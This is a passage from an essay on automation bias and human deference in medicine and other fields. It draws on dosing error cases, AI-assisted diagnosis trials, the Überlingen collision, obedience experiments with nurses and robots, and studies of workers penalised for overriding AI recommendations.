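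Wachter counts five or six opportunities to catch the error, but only some of them checked the dose itself. The two alerts compared it with a normal dose, and both were correct. The robot and the scanner could only reproduce the order. After the pharmacist approved it, the boy's safety depended on the nurse's sense that 38½ tablets was too many, and the equipment around her made her doubt easier to dismiss.

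The boy could have refused the tablets, but his mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He swallowed them one at a time. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* reports that the staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and numbness all over his body. He had a major seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but he recovered.

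UCSF's investigation found several causes, including an overly complicated ordering program, a busy and distracting pharmacy, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer (summarized by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, in *The downsides of automating health care*, 2015). The hospital did not fire anyone. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter said that patients are "far safer with computers than without them". The Ghent results support that judgment, at least for prescribing errors.

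### Trust in the machine and trust in colleagues

Wachter and Carr both explain the nurse's decision by automation bias, which means following a machine's output against other available evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *The Nurse*, in The Digital Doctor, opens by defining the term. The scan fits this explanation well. But she accepted the order partly because a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it. That is trust in colleagues, and she would have had the same reason with a paper chart. The allergy errors in Boston happened with mostly handwritten orders.

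This distinction affects what a hospital should do. If nurses trust the scanner too much, the hospital can teach them what a scan does and doesn't check. If they trust the doctor and the pharmacist, that training will do little, and the hospital has to make sure that someone examines each order before it is approved.

Trust in colleagues was especially misplaced at UCSF because nobody had decided on 38½ tablets. The dose resulted from a number the resident entered and a unit the software supplied. The people who handled the order after her assumed that she must have had a reason for such an odd dose, but she had never chosen it. A pharmacist might similarly assume that a physician had a reason for a detail that a drafting agent had inferred.

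Careful handling can also make a wrong dose more convincing. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman who arrived at a rehabilitation facility with an order for ten times her usual dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The facility's software did not accept milligrams, so the admitting resident correctly converted the dose to micrograms. The result, 625 micrograms instead of about 62, looked precise. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose, although hospital policy required a call to the physician. The nurse copied the dose into the medication record and gave the drug, and the patient died.

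In a Canadian case, a nurse investigated her doubts only after giving the drug. A physician who was not used to ordering insulin mistook "U-100", the insulin's concentration, for a dose of 100 units. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) explains that the pharmacy's software gave no warning because it had no upper limit for insulin. At the bedside, the system indicated that the patient, drug and dose were correct, and the nurse gave the injection. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada* (2016), she then had an "uneasy feeling" and looked up the patient's records, which showed that he had been taking 10 units. She gave him glucose in time to prevent serious harm.

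The article argues that before computers, a nurse would have checked the records first. This is a guess, and the Boston figures give some reason to doubt it. But the records that settled the question were available before the injection, and the nurse checked them only after acting on what the system showed.

Sometimes a second person checks the order but relies on the same wrong information. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a case in which an incorrect weight in the order entry system led to a double dose for a 17-month-old girl, and her mother caught the mistake. The pharmacy probably received the same weight, so the dose would have looked right to anyone who recalculated it there.

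Like the investigated chemotherapy errors, these cases can't show how often staff pass on a wrong order, but they do show how competent staff can do so. At UCSF and in the insulin case, the nurse also had the right suspicion. To find out how common the problem is, researchers have to deliberately give many people wrong suggestions and see what they do.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In one of the clearest experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists with different amounts of experience responded to suggestions they believed came from an AI system. According to TechTarget, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms, ten of them in a training set. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing what a breast image shows and how suspicious it is. The suggested ratings were sometimes wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast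 radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got most of the images wrong. If its AI system is usually right, a hospital that looks only at overall accuracy might therefore see little difference between radiologists who can catch the system's mistakes and those who can't.

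*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) also reports that the inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than the very experienced ones to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a more serious rating. Their average scores on the study's measure of bias were 4.0 and 1.2, respectively. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, which gave them an understandable reason to defer. The nurse at UCSF, who had ten months' experience and was working on an unfamiliar floor, was in a similar position.

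The percentages probably overstate the effect of the wrong suggestions, because no radiologist rates every mammogram correctly without help. The table doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images unaided, so the drop from about 80 percent to 20 doesn't directly measure bias. The difficulty of the images alone is less likely to explain the differences between the groups, because experience should then have helped on the other images too, and it made hardly any difference there.

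Training people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, includes a randomized trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled when a language model gave them wrong advice. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limitations, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

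Another trial in the same review is hard to reconcile with the idea that physicians simply adopt whatever a model produces. Physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Those with access scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. If the physicians with access had copied its answers, they should have scored about that high, so they must have overlooked, misunderstood or rejected much of what it could have provided.

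A difference in the tasks may explain why radiologists followed wrong suggestions while these physicians made little use of right ones. A suggested BI-RADS rating is a single value that a reader can accept at once. A physician using a chatbot on a diagnostic case has to decide what to ask, read the answer and fit it into an argument about the patient. If this explanation is right, drafted orders are more like the mammogram ratings, because the drug, dose and frequency are already filled in and approving them takes less effort than working them out again. Neither trial tested this.

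The second half of the definition, failing to act because a machine gave no warning, has had less attention, but it matters in hospitals that rely on warnings. In Ghent, the pharmacist found only one order for a drug to which the patient had a known allergy. The order was made in the software, which displayed a colored icon for allergies, but staff had recorded this allergy clearly in the chart without entering it in the software. The study doesn't report whether the physician looked at the chart. Someone used to the icon could easily take its absence to mean that the patient had no allergies. Still, the icon was probably an improvement overall, since 69 percent of patients on software had their allergy status properly recorded, compared with 2 percent on paper.

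People may also get worse at catching errors as they get used to AI help. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop. If the effect is real and extends to medical orders, hospital staff could become less able to catch the software's mistakes during the years when it makes few of them.

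These experiments tested advice, but an order puts people in a different position. The radiologists made their own judgments, saw AI suggestions that nobody had approved, and could reject them without justifying the decision to a colleague. The nurse at UCSF had an order in a doctor's name, approved by a pharmacist, and to question it she would have had to contact one of them while the boy waited for his medicine. People in her position might follow a wrong instruction more often than the radiologists did, as classic experiments on obedience would suggest. Or they might be more careful, because checking an order before giving a drug is part of a nurse's job. Researchers could test this by placing the same wrong orders in a simulated order chain, attributing some to software and others to a physician, and counting how many of each the staff stopped.

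## The view that people should depart from the machine less often

People who hold the third view also want to know how many correct orders staff delay or change. An experiment that planted only wrong orders would not measure this. In such an experiment, a nurse who refused every order would catch every planted error, but the same behavior would do a great deal of harm in practice.

Improvements in the software have strengthened their case. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes early research in which wrong recommendations often did more harm than correct ones did good. In simulators, for example, flawed advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. The article argues that the systems are now so good that the weak point is how people use them. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen goes further in *When Humans Add Negative Value*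 (2025), arguing that human involvement already makes AI perform worse in many cases, especially in analytical tasks. His essay is an opinion piece, but simple arithmetic shows how he could be right.

### When departures add errors

Suppose software issues 1,000 orders and 900 of them are right. If a nurse follows them all, 100 errors reach patients. Now suppose she departs from any order she thinks is wrong. She corrects half of the wrong orders, which removes 50 errors, but she also wrongly changes 10 percent of the right ones, which adds 90. The total rises to 140 errors.

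Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she spoils. If she never departs from the machine, the error rate is 1 − *a*. If she sometimes does, it is (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *af*. Departures therefore reduce errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table applies this condition to someone who corrects half of the wrong outputs.

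| Machine's accuracy | Wrong orders per 1,000 | Wrong orders she corrects | Right orders she can spoil before errors rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

So as the machine improves, a person who spots its errors as well as before can go from helping to doing harm. To keep helping, she has to depart from its correct orders much less often.

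The same ratio appears in Zhong's *Optimal Integration* (2025), a mathematical model of decisions that pass through several layers, each of which can correct errors or add new ones. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain the model's result that for two-way choices, whoever has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should decide last. They thought this was still likely to be a person, but that further progress could mean that the AI decides last or that people are left out altogether.

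The mammography experiment by Dratsch's team gives a rough idea of the ratio in practice. The very experienced radiologists would be more accurate than the AI only if it was right less than about 72 percent of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the break-even point is just under 50 percent. I calculated these figures from the published percentages, assuming that the radiologists would behave the same way with a better or worse AI system and that every wrong rating is equally bad.

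### How accurate the machines are

The best-known evidence that machines have become this accurate comes from Microsoft, which published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in Science in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. In each one, a physician or an AI started with a summary of two or three sentences, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and released a finding only when the physician or AI asked for it. MAI-DxO is one language model playing a panel of five doctors, including one whose job is to challenge the leading diagnosis.

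According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the system reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

The comparison with references answers part of an earlier criticism by Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), who objected in *AI vs doctors* that the first version deprived physicians of the textbooks and colleagues they normally rely on. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which still left them far behind. But the physicians still had no specialist colleagues to consult, and a generalist stumped by one of these cases would normally refer the patient to someone else.

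These scores limit how useful the physicians' disagreement with the AI could be. Even if the physicians had been right in every emergency case that the AI got wrong, they would have been right alone in 20 cases out of 100, and the AI would have been right alone in 53. A physician who knew only that the AI disagreed with them should have gone with the AI.

The gap was smaller in another study published in Science in 2026. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of emergency room cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1, which is now old, and says the tests included real emergency department cases. It recommends using such models as adjuncts until prospective studies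 have tested them.

Physicians and AI worked separately in Microsoft's comparison, so it can't show what happens when a person can depart from the AI's answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) comes closer to showing this, in a fact-checking experiment that paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false. Some participants saw the probability that a statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that statements given a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 90 percent of the time.

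When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better to follow it. Hadfield and Koh summarize the experiment as showing that delegating fully to AI worked better than combining people and AI.

However, the August 2026 version of the paper identifies a policy that is more accurate than full delegation. The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest after seeing its estimate. People did almost as well on those uncertain cases without seeing the estimate, so most of the benefit came from dividing up the work. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still leave a substantial share of the statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

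Participants in the experiment gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but were too confident in their own judgment, which may explain why people depart from the machine too often. If nurses are similar, telling them how reliable the software is may not help much, and a hospital would have to show them how often their own departures turn out to be right.

### An instruction that pilots must follow

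Aviation has a firm rule about departing from the instructions of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) that airliners carry. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon a collision could happen. It first warns the crew about the other plane. If the danger continues, it tells them to climb or descend, typically less than 40 seconds before the possible collision. When both planes have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

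On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew obeyed. The controller, who didn't know about either TCAS instruction, repeated his own, and the Russian crew kept descending. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

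Germany's accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known from a near miss over Japan in 2001, when a crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The violent maneuver that avoided a collision injured about 100 people. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

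The rule works because the task is narrow. TCAS has to choose a vertical maneuver, and the altitudes and closing speed of the aircraft provide most of the information required. The crew has only seconds to act, which is too little time to resolve a disagreement. Engineers can also measure the system's reliability by simulating many encounters. Pilots have another reason to comply because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's maneuvers. If one crew doesn't follow its instruction, the other crew can end up on a collision course even though it responded correctly.

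Even under this rule, a pilot may depart from the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, and a warning that the plane is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority over it. After Überlingen, engineers changed the software so that it would reverse its instructions more readily when one crew didn't follow them.

A sepsis protocol meets few of these conditions. The right treatment depends on both the infection and the patient's heart and kidneys, and a nurse usually has time to examine the patient before starting fluids. Reliability has also been a problem. Scientific American reports that many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic that later evaluations found substantially less accurate than marketed. Epic responds that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better.

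### Utah's prescription pilot

Prescription renewals are a more promising place to rely on the machine. In the Utah pilot, which began in the winter of 2025–26, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician originally wrote. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes opioid painkillers, stimulants for attention deficit disorder and injected drugs. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can issue renewals on its own and refers patients to a physician when uncertain. This resembles the policy that worked best in the fact-checking experiment, provided the system is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong.

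The main accuracy figure predates the pilot. Doctronic told the state that the AI's treatment plans had matched physicians' plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four. That is encouraging, but a match doesn't prove that the plan was right, and treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. The physicians' reviews are a better test because they concern actual renewals. But even if the reviewers found no mistakes in 250 renewals for one class of drug, the true error rate could still be a little over 1 percent.

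Supporters say the pilot frees clinicians' time, while physician associations oppose removing human oversight, according to Scientific American. The American Medical Association warned that using AI without physician input posed serious risks. One reason for concern is that a physician reviewing a renewal request may notice that a patient is overdue for a blood test or no longer needs the drug. A physician who clicks through a stack of requests at the end of the day may miss this too, so it is fairer to compare the pilot with the reviews physicians actually do. Patients may also run out of medicine when renewals are delayed.

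Renewals that the chatbot issues alone do not count as reviewed by a clinician under the draft language that Utah's AI office posted in November, so the case for them has to rest on the system's measured error rate.

### The patient in front of the nurse

A high average accuracy can hide a group of patients for whom the machine is usually wrong. Suppose a protocol gives the right treatment to 950 of 1,000 flagged patients. Forty of them have failing kidneys, and the treatment is right for only ten of those 40, compared with about 98 percent of the other patients. A nurse who sees a dialysis catheter, as Hart did, should therefore put the chance that the treatment is right at 25 percent rather than 95 percent.

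The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave a famous example of when to ignore a formula. It may predict that a man will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction. Defenders of the machine reply that people think they have found such exceptions more often than they really have. The fact-checking experiment supports them, since its participants trusted their own information too much. But a catheter is an observable fact with a known bearing on the treatment, so it is a better reason to depart from the machine than a general feeling that the software is wrong.

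*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) supports both sides. In its mathematical model, a person who correctly combines her own information with the AI's always adds something, however good the AI becomes. But if she ignores the overlap and counts the same evidence twice, a capable enough AI does better without her. Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment, suggested as a remedy that developers could train AI to concentrate on information the person isn't already using, in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. In a hospital, for example, software might search years of laboratory results while the nurse examines the patient.

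Microsoft's simulations can't show how useful the nurse's examination is, because the AI was given any finding it requested. When the published case didn't include a result, the second model in Nori and colleagues' setup generated a plausible one. On a ward, somebody has to notice a fact and record it before software can use it, and, as Obermeyer pointed out, clinicians notice things that never reach the record. The simulations in the 2025 version also included no healthy patients, so they couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

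But the simulations also suggest a way to reduce this problem. MAI-DxO asks questions before it reaches a conclusion, whereas the alert in Henderson led straight to a protocol. An agent that asked the nurse whether the patient was on dialysis might have recommended a different treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. EconoTimes reports no start date.

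The arithmetic for departures also changes when a nurse can question an order without replacing it. If she holds a correct order while she calls the physician, the patient usually loses some time, but a wrong order that she lets through may kill. Suppose the wrong order does 20 times as much harm as the delay. If the software is 99 percent accurate and the nurse catches half of its errors, she could question about 10 percent of the correct orders before she did more harm than good. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, that limit would be 0.5 percent. In an emergency, where a delay can also kill, she could question far fewer correct orders.

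## Do people treat a machine's order differently from its advice?

A nurse can question an order only if she notices that something is wrong and is willing to say so. In a 1966 experiment, nurses prepared an overdose when a stranger ordered it by telephone, and many of them had not noticed that the dose was too high.

### A doctor on the telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a test by Charles Hofling and his colleagues. A researcher calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorization when he arrived, in about ten minutes. The researchers had invented the drug and filled the box with harmless pills,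 and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient took one.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. They had at least four reasons to refuse: they didn't know the caller, hospital rules forbade giving drugs on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and the dose was twice the maximum on the box. Only one nurse asked who Dr. Smith was and why he was on the ward. The nurses later said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and got seriously annoyed if anyone refused.

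When the researchers interviewed the 21 nurses who had complied, about half said they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed it and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Who gave the order and what happens to people who refuse one matter only for the nurses who noticed. The rest never compared the order with the label, so replacing the doctor with a program, or the order with a suggestion, would help them only if it made them look at the dose.

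The split is uncertain because it relies on what the nurses said in interviews within about half an hour of the call. A nurse who had just prepared a double dose may have found it less embarrassing to say she had missed the number than to say she had seen it and gone ahead. Deference could therefore have been more common than the interviews suggest.

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson got almost the opposite result. They telephoned 18 hospital nurses and ordered an overdose, but the caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only two prepared to give it. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, attributes the refusals to the chance to discuss the decision. That may be right, but the researchers changed three things at once. Perhaps more nurses noticed the overdose because they knew Valium and could recognize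 an excessive dose without reading a label. The physician's name seems the least likely explanation, since most people would expect nurses to obey a doctor they know more readily than a stranger.

Neither experiment was large, but 21 of 22 and 2 of 18 are too far apart to be explained by chance. Nurses can stop nearly every wrong order or almost none, depending on the circumstances. A software-drafted order for a common drug, on a day shift with a pharmacist nearby, is closer to Rank and Jacobson's experiment. An order for an unfamiliar drug at night, with nobody to ask, is closer to Hofling's. The evening at UCSF was also closer to Hofling's, although that nurse did notice the strange dose.

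A more recent simulation falls between the two. Delaloye and colleagues (2020), as Simply Psychology reports, had an actor playing a senior physician give a wrong drug order to 48 teams practicing the resuscitation of a child. Exactly half followed it. Teams were more likely to do so when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when team members challenged one another poorly. The researchers did not control either factor, so these may not be causes.

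Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments offer some evidence that the form of an order matters as well as its source. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 people, 43.6 percent of whom went on to the maximum shock. Obedience varied with eight features of the situation, including how directive the experimenter was and how legitimate he seemed. This is a reason to expect people to follow an order more than a suggestion with the same content. But Milgram's versions differed in many ways besides wording, and his volunteers knew what they were being asked to do, so they did not have to spot a mistake.

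### Robots in charge

People say they don't want orders from a machine. *Taking Orders... From AI?*, an article from the consulting firm Korn Ferry, cites a survey in which three out of four workers accepted AI agents as coworkers but only 30 percent were comfortable being managed by one. Hofling's study suggests that such answers may not predict obedience. He also described the telephone call to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would have refused. The comparison with the nurses who received the call is rough, because most of the 33 were students and none had an impatient doctor on the line.

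In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba observed what people did when a robot gave the orders. They asked volunteers to rename computer files for what turned out to be 80 minutes, with the cover story that a machine learning system needed the data. For half of the volunteers, the experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. For the other half, it was a Nao, a robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice, which a hidden operator controlled from the next room. The researchers told everyone three times that they could leave whenever they liked.

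Volunteers who tried to quit heard up to four increasingly firm replies, starting with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." *Can robots be managers, too?*, a World Economic Forum article by two of the researchers, reports that 86 percent of those with the human experimenter kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 percent of those with the robot. Many argued with the robot or proposed compromises, then went back to renaming files. Some later said they thought the robot might be broken.

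So the robot had much less authority than the man, but still a substantial amount. The comparison probably understates how much authority a machine could have at work, because the robot was toy-sized and the man was an adult in a lab coat. On the other hand, IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may shift the role of authority from the robot to a person. If so, some volunteers were obeying the university rather than the robot.

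*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up, gives this reading some support. It compared several kinds of robot and found that about half of the participants kept going after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor whether people thought it was acting on its own made a detectable difference. Obedience seemed to depend more on whether people saw the robot as having authority.

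In hospitals, a machine rarely needs that authority itself, because a colleague usually passes its orders to the nurse. If people resist orders that come directly from a machine but obey a colleague, this arrangement removes much of the resistance.

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) describes an experiment in Toronto that tested the same robot in two roles. The experiment gave 32 people difficult memory and attention tasks. Each person answered, heard a suggestion from a humanoid robot called Pepper, and then gave a final answer. Pepper ran the experiment alone for half of them, while Saunderson ran it for the other half and introduced Pepper as a helper.

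The robot Pepper was less persuasive when it was in charge than when it was a helper. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the helper was about 60 percent persuasive with both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded around 25 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Each condition had only 16 people, so the difference between men and women is based on very few of them. Saunderson attributes the robot's weaker influence when in charge to people not seeing it as a legitimate authority, which fits what Haslam and colleagues found about Milgram's experimenter.

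Saunderson and Nejat also gave Pepper control over money. In one round it rewarded correct answers, and in another it penalized wrong ones, according to University of Toronto Engineering. People followed its suggestions more when it offered rewards. But a participant who rejected Pepper's suggestion and got the answer right lost nothing, so its suggestions were still advice rather than orders, despite its title and budget.

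Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, concluded instead that robots in power can influence decisions more than humans do. This need not conflict with Saunderson's result, because a robot can lose influence when put in charge and still have more than a human in the same position. The Toronto study can't rule this out, since no human gave suggestions in it. The Manitoba result is harder to reconcile with Hou and colleagues' because the human there was nearly twice as successful as the robot. It may matter that the Manitoba volunteers were deciding whether to continue a chore they already disliked. They were not looking for the right answer, so they had no reason to think the robot knew better.

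### Unethical instructions and mistaken ones

AI systems can now generate arguments for their instructions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether arguments make a difference. The researchers, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, divided 165 people into four groups and gave them 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

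One group answered without outside influence. Each participant in a second group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system. The voice gave one of these groups only an answer, and for the other it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what people generally consider right.

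The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the six actors did, and the AI that gave none swayed them significantly less. Participants also wrote each answer on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that gave none. People often went along with the actors while privately disagreeing, but those who sided with the AI after hearing its reasons seem to have believed their answers.

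If the same happens at work, a wrong instruction could be harder to recover from when a machine explains it than when a supervisor insists on it. A nurse who gives a drug despite private doubts may look up the record afterwards, as the nurse in the Canadian insulin case did, but has less reason to look if a plausible explanation has settled those doubts.

The study's measure of conformity is unclear, though. It is the distance between a person's answers and "predicted" answers derived from the control group, and a smaller distance counts as more conformity. That makes sense only if the predicted answers were the scripted ones. If they were the control group's own answers, the ranking would be reversed. The interviews support the published interpretation, since participants who heard no reasons tended to dismiss the AI as undertrained or as a "soulless machine", while those who heard reasons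 called it knowledgeable and fast. Even so, another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

The AI also gave no orders. It stated an opinion, and participants were free to ignore it.

Moral dilemmas also differ from most wrong orders in that participants could tell an answer was objectionable just by hearing it. Likewise, a nurse told by a manager, human or machine, to falsify a chart sees the problem immediately and only has to decide whether to comply. But if an order is for 7 milligrams per kilogram instead of 7 milligrams, nothing in it is offensive, and the nurse first has to realize that it is wrong.

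Someone who would never falsify a chart might therefore still give 38½ tablets. Experiments with plainly unethical instructions can show how often people defer to a machine against their own judgment, as about half of Hofling's nurses deferred to a doctor. The other half had formed no judgment about the dose, and these experiments provide almost no evidence about that kind of failure.

Fewer experiments have tested directions that are merely mistaken. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) describes one in which 42 volunteers followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. In some cases the robot first led them into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then staged an emergency, and people still trusted the robot to guide them. The robot's mistakes had been easy to see, so this trust can't be explained only by a failure to notice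 them. People may have assumed that a robot built for emergencies could find the way out even if it was bad at finding conference rooms.

### What it costs to depart

None of these robots could punish anyone for disobeying, but managers can. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (2025) reports that researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, a business school, found that managers punish workers for disobeying a machine even when it is only supposed to be giving advice.

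In this laboratory experiment, an AI model made a recommendation, and a decision-maker either followed it or chose something else. A manager then set the decision-maker's bonus. According to the announcement on ResponseSource, a press release service, the researchers also varied whether managers saw all of the recommendations, just one or none. Managers paid lower bonuses to people who went against the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better result. Decision-makers responded by following the AI against their better judgment, and the quality of their decisions fell.

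Gaskell adds in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that the penalties were especially likely when the decision turned out badly. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the penalties, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its strength.

A penalty of this kind turns advice into an instruction, even if the software still labels it a recommendation, because a worker who expects to lose money for choosing differently has to justify that choice.

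The larger the penalty for departing from the AI's choice, the surer a worker has to be of her own. Suppose a good result earns a $100 bonus, and she thinks the AI's choice has a 60 percent chance of success. With no penalty, she should depart from it whenever she thinks her own choice has a better chance. Following the AI earns her $60 on average, so if the manager deducts $20 for any departure, her own choice needs more than an 80 percent chance of success to be worth making.

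Punishing workers only for departures that fail has a similar effect. If a worker loses $50 for a failed departure and nothing for a successful one, she needs to be more than 73 percent sure of her own choice before she departs from the recommendation. A worker who is 70 percent sure will therefore follow a recommendation that she thinks is worse, and the manager will never learn what she knew. The manager may think this is fair, since nobody loses money for being right.

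Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were too confident in their own judgment, and a modest penalty for overriding good software might offset that kind of overconfidence. But the penalty applies equally to a nurse with a vague feeling and a nurse who has seen a dialysis catheter. The Frankfurt and Berlin researchers recommend that managers examine the reasons for a departure, which would at least let them treat the two nurses differently.

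Courts provide evidence of the same pressure outside the laboratory. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied judges deciding whether defendants could go free before trial. Only some cases came with an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40 percent.

Albright's results fit the explanation that the recommendation changed the consequences judges face for a mistake, rather than their estimates of the risk. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while a judge who ignored it has to explain why. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this mathematically by treating the recommendation as a default and adding a penalty for departing from it. They give the example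 of a doctor who fears the consequences of deviating.

A sepsis protocol gives a nurse similar protection from blame, though less than a judge has, because the nurse personally hangs the IV bag. Krackow and Blass (1995), cited by JoVE, found that nurses who refused an order felt more personally responsible than those who complied. Moving responsibility onto the machine could therefore make refusal less likely.

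Some companies may be doing this without meaning to. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group study in which nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union said their organization presented AI as a teammate or an employee. People were more likely to blame AI for mistakes when it was presented this way. The study did not examine whether they also obeyed it more, but a doubtful instruction is easier to follow if the AI will be blamed for the result.

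Pressure from an evaluator can also make people less likely to follow a machine's advice. In Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers made their own choice in an image task, then saw a recommendation from an AI they knew to be 85 percent accurate. Rehiring depended partly on their scores, which should have encouraged them to use the AI. According to the summary in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), workers used the AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

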